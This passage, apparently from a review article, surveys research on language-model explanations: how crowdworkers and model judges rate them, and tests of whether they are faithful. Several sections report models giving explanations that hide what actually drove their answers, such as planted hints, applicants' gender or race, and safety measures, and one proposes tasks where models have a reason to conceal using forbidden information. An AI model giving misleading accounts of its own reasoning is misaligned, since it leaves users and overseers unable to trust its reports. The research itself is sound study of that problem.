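On CommonsenseQA, it reached an average precision of 54.1, compared with 64.0 for the full filter and 31.6 for random scoring, so it achieved about 70% of the full filter's advantage over random scoring. On SNLI, it achieved about half of the advantage, scoring 30.6 compared with 47.6 for the full filter and 14.4 for random scoring. The researchers suggest that shallow features such as grammar and factuality may underlie people's judgments.

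That reading is possible, but the result doesn't establish it. Without seeing the question, a classifier can learn to spot sentences that are plainly false. Many explanations also reveal the question. Anyone who reads "After peeing, the bladder is empty" can guess the question and tell that the sentence adds nothing to it. The workers did see the item, so they could have been judging how well the explanation fit it. If well-written explanations also tend to fit their questions better, a classifier can predict those verdicts from the writing alone.

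The classifier was also much weaker at the task the filter is meant for, choosing the best of five explanations for a CommonsenseQA question. All three workers had accepted its choice 47.3% of the time, compared with 52.0% for choices based on GPT-3's own probability and 59.9% for the full filter's choices. The explanation alone helps to separate good explanations from bad across many questions, some of which are easier to explain than others, but it helps less in choosing between explanations for the same question.

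A better test of whether people reward polish is to change the polish and leave the content alone. Brassard and colleagues came close to this by having GPT-3.5 improve the fluency of some human-written explanations, with instructions to change nothing else and no access to the questions. Among CoS-E explanations, workers called 34% of the originals and 72% of the polished versions well written, but the average overall score was only 0.17 stars higher for the polished versions (2.06 against 1.89). For COPA-SSE, a set of explanations for questions about cause and effect, the well-written share was 45% for the originals and 82% for the polished versions, and the score was 0.43 stars higher. Polish raised scores on its own, but by far less than the gap of more than a star between CoS-E and ECQA, whose own writing is uneven.

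Acceptability judgments seem less reliable as a measure of an explanation's content. Wiegreffe and colleagues split GPT-3's CommonsenseQA explanations, all of which were for the gold label, by whether GPT-3 had answered the question correctly when asked separately. Workers rated the explanations for questions GPT-3 got wrong as less factual (0.7 against 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1) and much less supportive of the label (0.3 against 0.7). Yet average acceptability was 0.5 in both groups. The explanations for the questions GPT-3 got wrong contained more new information, which may have made up for their faults. Still, acceptability ratings alone would not have revealed the large difference in label support.

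### What the workers had to ignore

The instructions told workers not to reject an explanation for reasons such as a wrong gold label or a minor grammatical error. If a sentence was cut off, workers had to judge the part they could see. The task form also has a rule, marked as new, that workers should accept an explanation if any part of it is good enough. The researchers apparently added this rule after the work had begun.

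Grammar correlated with acceptability more than anything else, although workers were told to ignore minor errors. They may have disregarded that instruction, but it is at least as likely that the errors weren't minor, since many CoS-E explanations aren't sentences.

When the other CommonsenseQA options are hidden, workers can't judge an explanation's adequacy by whether it rules those options out. For example, a worker who sees only the answer "air" has no reason to fault "A frisbee floats on air" for failing to rule out the park, or to credit an ECQA explanation for ruling it out.

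ACORN's results suggest that hiding the options is only part of the reason. Its workers saw the options, because they had to say which of them an explanation supported. They found that 96% of the ECQA explanations clearly showed the difference between the answers, compared with 1% of those GPT-3.5 wrote for CommonsenseQA. They still gave GPT-3.5's explanations a slightly higher overall score, 3.20 stars against 3.05. ECQA's grammar may explain this, as workers called only 57% of its explanations well written, compared with 97% of GPT-3.5's. Either way, the workers didn't seem to put much value on arguments against the wrong answers.

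### Whose verdict

Wiegreffe and colleagues accepted only workers in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, as a proxy for good English. They expected most to come from the United States or Canada, because other colleagues had found this even with looser location rules. They warn that people elsewhere may judge explanations quite differently.

Workers also had to pass an exam, which the researchers marked against their own answers. The first 17 candidates matched between 5 and 14 of the 18 answers, and after that, candidates needed to match at least 11, the median score, to pass. The verdicts therefore come from people who already judged explanations somewhat as the researchers did, and the researchers had also written the examples that GPT-3 imitated. For SNLI, all the verdicts in the filter's training and validation data came from just 14 people.

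Where workers live affects their verdicts on explanations more than it would affect their counts of objects in a photograph. *LiTEx* (2025) sorted the reasoning in e-SNLI explanations into eight types. The most common, at 31%, relies on customs, social norms or what usually causes what. The paper's examples of such knowledge include the claim that wearing white to a funeral is inappropriate, which is true in some cultures and false in others.

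The filter's ranking of the SNLI explanations matched new workers' verdicts as well as it matched the first group's. The seven new workers were also about as strict, unanimously accepting 171 explanations compared with the first group's 181. The explanation-only classifier did worse on the new verdicts (25.9, down from 30.6), so whatever the filter learned about how an explanation fits its item carried over better than what it learned from the explanation alone.

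This is good evidence that the filter hadn't just learned the quirks of 14 people. But the new workers came from the same countries and met the same entry requirements, and nobody repeated the test on CommonsenseQA. The result shows that people within one group share the standard, and Schuff and colleagues think such a study can't show more than that. They argue that an explanation is always an explanation *to someone*, so its quality can be measured objectively within a group of similar people, but the result may not apply to anyone else. They add that people with different goals want different things from an explanation. The crowdworkers had no goal beyond finishing the task, and whether their ratings predict usefulness is a separate question.

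### More than one right answer

Some disagreement among raters is noise, but some of it comes from careful people who read the same item differently. Averaging the votes treats all of it as noise around a true verdict.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from legitimate differences in labelling. They used 500 NLI items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators, three computational linguistics students and one of the researchers, gave each item one or more labels and wrote a sentence explaining each label, producing 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the pairs, including their own, without the annotators' names and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.

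In one item, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two of the four annotators had chosen "neutral", because the premise includes a minimum price but no maximum. All four later accepted both explanations. The third had chosen "entailment" with the explanation "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which all four rejected, including the annotator who wrote it. The fourth had chosen "contradiction", because the price in the text is 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Two of the other three accepted that explanation, but the annotator who wrote it no longer did.

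Annotators rejected 11% of their own explanations in the second round, a few months after writing them, so a filter can't be expected to predict every verdict. But disagreement over labels remained. After Weber-Genzel and colleagues discarded every label for which no annotator still accepted their own explanation, an average of 1.50 labels per item were left. When they instead kept only the explanations that at least two of the three other annotators accepted, the average was 1.28. The researchers had picked contentious items, so the averages for a typical NLI dataset would be lower.

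Wiegreffe and colleagues' method doesn't account for this kind of variation because it uses only the gold label. When a second label is defensible, the best explanation may be one that GPT-3 was never prompted to write and the filter never evaluated.

People who agree on the label can also have different reasons for it. One SNLI contradiction is between a sweatshirt and a tank top. One annotator explained that people don't usually wear the two together, another that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. *LiTEx* found more than one type of reason for 613 of 1,002 e-SNLI items, each with three explanations. The share was 78% for entailment, 57% for contradiction and 48% for neutral.

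Two annotators agreed closely on which type of reasoning an explanation used, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure for two raters that is read like alpha). The alpha for whether e-SNLI explanations were acceptable was 0.15. Trained annotators can be expected to agree more than crowdworkers, and part of the gap comes from the uniform quality of e-SNLI. Even so, agreeing on the type of reasoning in an explanation seems much easier than agreeing on whether the explanation is acceptable.

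Differences between people can also be systematic. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats human labels as measurements with error, and uses the two rounds of VariErr NLI to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ. Such differences matter for acceptability too. If one worker is always strict, whether an explanation is accepted unanimously depends partly on whether that worker was one of the three who judged it.

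### Language models as judges

Collecting ratings from people is slow, and a language model can rate any explanation at almost no cost. Brassard and colleagues tested whether the model ratings are useful by giving several models the same guidelines as their crowdworkers, word for word, and comparing the ratings. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. The second column gives alpha among the workers, the third gives alpha when GPT-4o replaced one of them at random, and the last gives GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the majority rating.

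| Criterion | Alpha, workers | Alpha, with GPT-4o | Correlation with majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answer it supports | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Contrasts the answers | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Relevant | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Overall quality | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| New information | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Unnecessary information | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Factual | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Well written | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

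Replacing a worker with GPT-4o left agreement among raters about the same or raised it slightly, so GPT-4o's ratings differed from the others no more than a typical worker's did. GPT-4o matched the majority most closely on which answer an explanation supports and whether it contrasts the options, where workers also agreed with each other. It matched least closely on whether an explanation includes unnecessary information.

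Brassard and colleagues also tried adding a model to a smaller panel. This moved the panel's ratings slightly closer to the original majority when there were one or two workers, but made them slightly worse when there were three. Two workers plus a model reached a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for three workers. They therefore advise using models during development and for filtering, and keeping people for the final evaluation.

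However, the comparison favors the humans. The target was the majority view of all five workers, so any three of them had supplied three of the five votes they were being compared with, while the model's predictions didn't count toward the target. Panels of new workers would have been a fairer benchmark, and the model's disadvantage would probably have been smaller.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues gave GPT-4 the harder task of judging whether the explanations for each label made sense, in order to find the labels that annotators later disowned. Its average precision was 31.3, compared with 14.7 for random ranking and 46.5 for ranking by how many of the other three annotators had accepted each explanation. Of the 100 labels GPT-4 ranked as most suspicious, 46 were errors, compared with 47 for the ranking based on annotators' votes. GPT-4 was thus nearly as good as trained people at picking out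 the clearest mistakes, but fell behind further down the list.

These models are now two or more years old, and current ones may match people better. Newer studies often rely on model judges, as Ghafoor and colleagues did in 2026, but how well these judges match people still varies. In Yang and colleagues' 2025 comparison, Themis followed human ratings much more closely than Auto-J did, and neither did as well as the acceptability filter. Even a model that predicts crowdworkers' verdicts perfectly will accept explanations that support the label poorly if the crowdworkers accept them.

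## Do the explanations describe how the model decided?

Researchers can check a label against the gold label and a claim about a premise against the premise itself. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) point out in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that there is no such reference for checking an explanation's faithfulness, because the reasoning behind a language model's answer is usually unknown.

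Researchers can observe how a model behaves. In the example of the sleeping man, the word-spotting model's explanation implies that its answer should change when the premise says he is lying in bed. The answer stays the same, so researchers can tell that the explanation is unfaithful without looking inside the model.

A mismatch like this is good evidence that an explanation is unfaithful, but a match is much weaker evidence that it is faithful, because the result depends on which changes the researcher tries. If the researcher had instead changed "sleeping" to "awake" in the hypothesis, the model's answer would probably have changed as the explanation implies, and the researcher would have missed the fault.

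Most tests use this idea in one of two ways. Some change the input and check whether the explanation mentions whatever changed the answer. Others check whether seeing the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs more accurately. Both kinds of test work even when the model writes its explanation after answering.

### Does the explanation mention what changed the answer?

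In early tests, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*) put misleading hints in prompts, such as a suggestion that the user favoured a particular answer. The models tended to choose that answer, but gave other reasons in their explanations.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, trained T5 models to label items and explain the labels, then searched for inserted words that changed the label without appearing in the new explanation. In one SNLI item, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". Adding "blue" before "suit" changed the label from neutral to contradiction, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention "blue".

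On CoS-E, the search succeeded for up to 59% of test items. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. They tried up to 32 insertions per item and needed only one to succeed, so a longer search would have succeeded on more items.

A model could pass this test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, closed that loophole by requiring explanations to mention influential words *more often* than uninfluential ones. They measure the influence of an insertion by how far it shifts the model's probabilities. If *P* is the probability of each label before the insertion and *Q* the probability after it, the influence is

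*I* = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|,

added up over all labels *y*. It runs from 0 (no effect) to 1. The mention score *M* is 1 if the new explanation contains the inserted word and 0 if it doesn't. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two over all insertions:

*r* = Σ(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)(*Mᵢ* − *M̄*) / √[Σ(*Iᵢ* − *Ī*)² · Σ(*Mᵢ* − *M̄*)²],

where *Ī* and *M̄* are averages. A model that repeats its whole input gets no credit, because its mentions have no connection with influence.

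*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, includes two cases that show how the scoring works. Both use Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion weights. In one item, a teacher warns her students about their behaviour in a museum, and the hypothesis is that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. The model assigned all its probability to neutral. With "exultantly" inserted before "enjoy", it assigned 97.2% to contradiction and 2.8% to neutral, so *I* = ½(0.972 + 0.972) ≈ 0.97. The explanation mentioned the inserted word, so *M* = 1.

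In the other item, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. Calling the building "greyish" moved the model from 99.8% neutral to 93.8% entailment, an influence of 0.94. The explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. It didn't mention "greyish", so *M* = 0.

In the 2024 study, the largest Llama 2 model scored 0.41 on e-SNLI, 0.17 on ComVE and 0.08 on ECQA when it predicted before explaining. ECQA had looked best on the older test, where its explanations left out 24% of the label-changing words, compared with 29% on e-SNLI and 70% on ComVE. ECQA-style explanations repeat so much of the question that they mention most inserted words, whether or not those words affected the prediction.

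The correlation has its own bias, which Siegel and colleagues examined in 2025 using 75 models from 13 families. Random insertions rarely change a model's label. On ComVE, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's. A hypothetical example, with invented mention counts, compares a model that writes short explanations with one that writes long ones when 14 of 1,000 insertions change the label.

| Explanations | Mentioned, of 14 words that changed the label | Mentioned, of 986 that did not | Correlation |
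|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | 49 | 0.23 |
| Long | 13 | 493 | 0.10 |

The long explanations leave out only one influential word. Both models mention influential words more often than other words by a similar margin (45 and 43 percentage points), but the correlation is less than half as high for the long explanations. This is because uninfluential words are so common that mentioning them lowers the correlation more than leaving out influential ones does. Siegel and colleagues therefore added a measure that compares the two mention rates and combines results from prompts asking for explanations of different lengths. By both measures, faithfulness rose with a model's accuracy and, within each model family, with its size.

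Checking for a single word is crude because a nonsensical explanation would pass if it contained "greyish", and an explanation that used a synonym would fail.

### From words to concepts

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed concepts instead of words. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited the applicants' ages, traits and skills. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. None of the explanations for either version mentioned gender.

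They calculate two numbers for every concept in a question. The causal effect measures how much the model's answers change when the concept changes:

CE = average of *D*(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original question),

where *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. For gender in the nursing question, it is 0.70 · ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 · ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations, across both versions of the question, that present the concept as a reason. For gender, that is 0. The question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers over all its concepts, so a concept with a large effect and no mentions pulls the score down.

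A second language model lists the concepts, rewrites the questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. A single question has few concepts, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information across the dataset. The method reveals what the explanations leave out. On questions about social bias, explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hid the influence of the models' safety measures, and some hid social bias. On medical questions, explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered.

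Changing one concept at a time can produce impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to breast cancer records, and one rewritten patient was in her thirties but had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about such a patient may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

### Can an observer predict the next answer?

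Another reason Mayne and colleagues wanted a new test is that planted cues rarely change newer models' answers. When a cue doesn't change the answer, its absence from the explanation doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful. The researchers quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company admitted that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness.

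Their test starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question about one record, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar record from the same dataset, differing in one or two features.
3. A predictor, which is also a language model, sees the first record, the model's answer and the second record. It predicts the model's answer to the second record, once without the explanation and once with it.
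4. The model answers the question about the second record, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The simulatability gain is the predictor's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. A predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (*A*with − *A*without) / (1 − *A*without)

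If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalized gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. A rise from 50% to 56% is also six points, but the normalized gain is only 0.12. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

The study tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees who may leave, incomes above $50,000 and bank customers who may open a deposit account. For the seventh, the researchers used a program to generate moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. The researchers evaluated each model with five predictors: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 mini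 and Gemini 3 Flash.

The table shows averages over the predictors for 11 of the models. The last column gives the share of explanations for which all five predictors were wrong, which the paper reports for ten models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
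| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 79.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 79.5% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

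Explanations helped predictors anticipate the answers of all 18 models, with normalized gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the best models, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. Predictors that had read GPT-5.2's explanations still mispredicted 18% of its answers.

Some of those errors are unavoidable, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues had two models answer repeatedly and estimated that the best possible score was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore accounts for the smaller part of the shortfall.

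The normalized gain increased with model size only up to a point. It rose with every step in size among the six Qwen 3 models, but the proprietary models showed no such trend, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 (33.8%). This is compatible with the rising trend that Siegel and colleagues found, because the models they could rank by size had at most 72 billion weights.

### Its own explanation or another model's

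Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one unrelated to how the model decided. To test this, Mayne and colleagues took the top models of each family and replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
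| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors anticipate its answers better than another model's explanation did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. In their explanations, GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. When a second version of her record gave her a higher degree and a few more years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model when they had its own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

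But the advantage was only about two to four percentage points. Explanations from a model that hadn't made the decision provided roughly nine-tenths of the gain. This may be partly because models weigh the same facts in similar ways, so one model's explanation happens to be true of another.

Explanations may instead work mainly by making the predictor less likely to predict a changed answer. In cases where the model's answer stayed the same, the predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without an explanation and 18% of the time with one. An explanation that only made the first answer sound well supported could have much the same effect.

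The small remaining advantage is therefore the study's best evidence that explanations contain something specific to the model. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to "privileged access" to self-knowledge. The Gemma models also had this advantage, even though they don't write out private reasoning before they answer, so copying from such reasoning can't fully account for it.

It doesn't follow that the models observe themselves deciding. A model that learned to weigh length of service heavily may also tend to write about it, without any record of the particular decision. The researchers also randomized whether the explanation came before or after the answer. When it came first, the model may have just followed what it had written. Someone who only wants good predictions can ignore these differences, but they matter for whether the explanation reports how the model decided.

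### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. Rates ranged from about 6% to 15% across models and were highest for the two smallest. The label is a little harsh, since some of these predictions would have been wrong without the explanation too.

In one moral dilemma, a car's brakes have failed. If it continues, it hits a barrier and kills the four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that keeping to the current path is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch.

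A predictor who believed either explanation would expect the car to continue both times. Each model answered each version only once, so a single switch could be chance, but gender is a plausible hidden factor because two models switched in the same direction on the same question. The moral dilemmas had the lowest average normalized gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, which means its explanations made predictions less accurate.

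Hidden social bias doesn't seem to explain most failures, though. On the income questions, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.5 times as likely, while changing race, sex or age made almost no difference. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the relevant facts.

In one exception, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, citing her occupation as the dominant factor. Its explanation covered the gender pay gap at length but not race or marital status. Yet the model reversed its prediction for a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same.

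Explanations improved predictions more when the model's stated confidence was high (11.9 points) than when it was low (4.5 points). However, its low-confidence answers were correct more often than its high-confidence ones (68% against 57%).

### Checks against feature attributions

A feature attribution estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer, usually by changing parts of the input and measuring the effect on the output. It doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself, so it provides a separate check on the model's explanations.

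AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, made this comparison for four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models predicted bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tables of financial data. The researchers asked each model whether each feature would have a positive, negative or neutral impact, then compared its reply with the direction given by SHAP, a widely used attribution method. On average, the two agreed on 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and prompt. Guessing among the three replies would give 33% agreement.

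This result looks much worse than Mayne and colleagues', but the prompt asked about a feature's impact on "the classification task". That is an easier question than the one the study was meant to test, which was how the model itself used the feature. A model could correctly reply that high profits make bankruptcy less likely and still misuse profits in its own predictions. The predictions were also close to chance, with average areas under the ROC curve between 0.53 and 0.64 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the models may have had no stable way of deciding to describe.

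Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared how useful attributions and self-explanations are, but did not check one against the other. Three open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

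| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, by attribution | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word or phrase, by attribution | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Model's explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

A template that only named the most influential sentence was at least three times as useful for predicting the model's answers as the explanation the model wrote after answering. Step-by-step reasoning was the most useful, but much of its value wasn't specific to the model, since Llama's reasoning also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

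Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to the user helped predictors more than their reasoning did. The reasoning was about five times as long, which may have made the useful parts harder to find. In Hong and Roth's test, a long chain of reasoning could help by repeating facts from the passage that are also relevant to the second question. Reasoning has less opportunity to help in this way in Mayne and colleagues' test, which uses pairs of records.

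### Do the tests measure faithfulness?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing tests don't suit self-explanations. They doubt that a language model can explain its decisions at all, because it writes an explanation by the same process as any other text, with no access to information about how it reached the answer. Their case against the tests concerns those that alter the input, and rests on the way language models react to alterations:

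- The same prompt can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, so one run proves little.
- Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change the answer. A test may then blame the explanation for what is only the model's sensitivity to wording.
- A model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. It may still call a review positive, for example, after someone has removed every word that expresses a feeling.
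- Altered text can be unnatural, or contain patterns that the model exploits.

Randomness and unnatural text are practical problems that better experiments can reduce. Siegel and colleagues used greedy decoding. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of randomness and mostly used real records. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the prompt for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, the normalized gain stayed between 26% and 30%.

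A weaker objection to the test is that the model may be ignoring the input. If an explanation cites the words "wonderful acting" and the model's answer stays the same without them, the test has probably found an unfaithful explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

The comma raises a harder question about what a faithful explanation should contain. Atanasova and colleagues hold that an explanation should point to the inserted words because inserting them changed the answer, although they grant that an insertion may work indirectly by shifting the model's attention to other parts of the text. By that standard, the explanation that the man is outdoors should mention that the building is greyish. No person would give this as a reason, but a reader who wants to know when the model's answer will change needs this information.

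Herrewijnen and colleagues exclude prediction tests from their discussion, so their paper doesn't directly challenge Mayne and colleagues' method. That method has its own limits, one of which is that it uses models rather than people as predictors. The five predictors broadly agreed on which models had the most helpful explanations, but not on how much they helped. By the same formula, the two strongest predictors had normalized gains of about 23% and 24%, and the other three between 33% and 36%. The score therefore depends on both the model giving the explanations and the predictor reading them. People bring different assumptions and might gain more or less. The method also doesn't test whether explanations help people make better decisions.

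The tasks also suit the test unusually well. Each record has between 8 and 13 features, and the prompt required the model to list the most important ones along with its explanation. Predictors saw that list, then chose between two answers after one or two of the same features changed. An ordinary text, such as an SNLI premise, isn't divided into features in advance.

When Mayne and colleagues tried the method on BBQ, a set of written questions about social stereotypes, the normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main study. Scores were also low on the moral dilemmas, so the subject matter, rather than the format, may explain the drop. Until someone tests a wider range of texts, the main result is best read as a finding about short lists of facts.

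Parcalabescu and Frank make a more basic objection, that many so-called faithfulness tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other. This applies most clearly to a test in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), which edits the explanation instead of the input. The model answers a question with its own explanation in the prompt, rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and answers again using the new version. If it switches to that answer, the explanation counts as faithful. A model that always gave the answer supported by the explanation in its prompt would get a perfect score, however it had reached its original answer.

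One way to check a faithfulness test is to run it on explanations known to be bad. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) describes a check in which the system writing the explanation is given only the premise, only the hypothesis or only the label. A sound test should score these explanations below those from a system given all three. This check can reveal a test that passes every explanation, but it can't show that a test identifies faithful ones, because a system given all three may still write an unfaithful explanation.

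None of these experiments tests models that have a reason to conceal how they decide. Siegel and colleagues note that on commonsense tasks, an accurate model probably doesn't have to choose between a convincing explanation and a true one. They suggest testing models on tasks where the highest score requires using information that the instructions tell them to ignore. A model that uses this information to score higher has a reason to conceal that it did so, and the researchers know what a true explanation would mention.

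## Does choosing explanations by approval make them more faithful?

The acceptability filter that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained scores an explanation using only the text of the item, its gold label and the explanation itself. Faithfulness also depends on how the model reached its answer, and the filter has no information about that. If two models give the same label and the same explanation for an item, the filter gives both explanations the same score, even if the models reached the label in different ways.

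In the example of the sleeping man, the filter can't distinguish the word-spotting model from the one that compares the premise with the hypothesis. More crowdworkers or a larger filter wouldn't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to distinguish them.

This proves that approval can't guarantee faithfulness. The two might still tend to go together.

### When approval would help

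When a model bases its decision on good reasons, a faithful explanation will state those reasons. People approve of good reasons, so the explanation they approve of may often be the faithful one.

Whether this works depends on which explanations people reject. Suppose a share *f* of a model's candidate explanations is faithful, and people accept a share *a* of the faithful ones and a share *b* of the unfaithful ones. Among the accepted explanations, the faithful share is

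*f* · *a* / [*f* · *a* + (1 − *f*) · *b*],

which is higher than *f* only if *a* is higher than *b*. The next table applies this to the two models, with invented numbers.

| Model | Faithful before filtering | Faithful ones accepted | Unfaithful ones accepted | Faithful after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the sentences | 40% | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| Spots the word | 10% | 5% | 50% | 1% |

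The same filter makes the first model's explanations more faithful but removes nearly all of the second model's faithful ones, because people reject explanations such as "the hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'" as poor justifications. Choosing explanations by approval therefore helps if the model decides for reasons that people would accept, but whether it does is much of what a reader wanted to learn from the explanation.

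Siegel and colleagues found that more accurate models give more faithful explanations. This fits the hopeful view that choosing explanations by approval makes them more faithful, but the study compares different models rather than several explanations from one model. A direct test would have people rate several explanations of the same answer, test each explanation for faithfulness, and check whether the ratings predict the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues' data allow only a rougher check.

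### Explaining labels that GPT-3 didn't choose

Wiegreffe and colleagues split their ratings of GPT-3's explanations by whether GPT-3 chose the gold label when it answered on its own. It did so for about half the items on each task, while guessing would get 20% right on CommonsenseQA and 33% on SNLI. The table shows the results for both tasks on the same scale, from −1 to 1.

| Items | Number | Factual | New information | Label support | Acceptable |
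|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, chose the gold label | 127 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| CommonsenseQA, chose another label | 123 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| SNLI, chose the gold label | 115 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| SNLI, chose another label | 135 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Explanations for the gold label were rated as acceptable on CommonsenseQA, and slightly more acceptable on SNLI, when GPT-3 had chosen a different label as when it had chosen the gold one. No explanation could truthfully describe why GPT-3 chose a label it hadn't chosen, so acceptability should have been lower for those items if people approved more of faithful explanations.

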